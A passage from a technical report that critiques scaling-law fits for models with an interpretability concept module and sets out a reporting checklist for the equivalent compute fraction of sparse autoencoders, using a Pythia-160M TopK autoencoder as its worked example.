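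Madsen and colleagues compare fitted exponents instead. For models that predict the next token, loss falls as compute to the power −0.060 without the concept module and −0.070 with it. They describe the module's overhead as a small offset that does not grow with scale. But a fixed difference in exponents does not correspond to a fixed compute overhead, and taken literally, the fits imply that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it. They give a good reason not to take the fits literally, which is that the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in their 8-billion-parameter one. This puts the smallest models with the module at a disadvantage and makes their curve look too steep.

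The fitted irreducible losses are also unreliable. They are 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 nats with it, and the 90% interval for the second runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. It is safer to calculate the score by interpolating between measured models, preferably large ones.

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but those models also differ from it in data and training recipe, so the comparison is not matched. Even a good score in a matched comparison would not show how much of the prediction depends on labelled concepts, because the loss also includes the contributions of the unlabelled concepts and the remainder.

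### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to check or compare an equivalent compute fraction. The example is one of Yin and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, with the conversion calculated for this report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject model and training data | Pythia-160M, about 300 billion tokens |
| Places replaced | one, the residual stream after layer 8 |
| Autoencoder | TopK, 4,096 latents, 99.5% alive, L0 of 160 |
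| Test text | OpenWebText, 3,200 windows of 128 tokens, special tokens excluded |
| Clean, spliced-in and ablated losses | increase of 0.125 nats, 98.3% recovered against zero ablation; add all three losses |
| Confidence interval | to add, from paired differences between windows |
| Reference curve | refitted Chinchilla law, smaller models with the same tokens per parameter |
| Position of the clean loss | assumed to lie on the curve; check |
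| Equivalent compute fraction | 44% (16% against same-sized models trained on fewer tokens) |
| Separate test of the latents | to add, such as explanation reconstruction |

The borrowed reference curve is the weakest input to the 44% estimate. It puts the matching model at about 106 million parameters and 200 billion training tokens. Training one slightly smaller model and one slightly larger model with Pythia's data and recipe would replace the estimate with a measurement.
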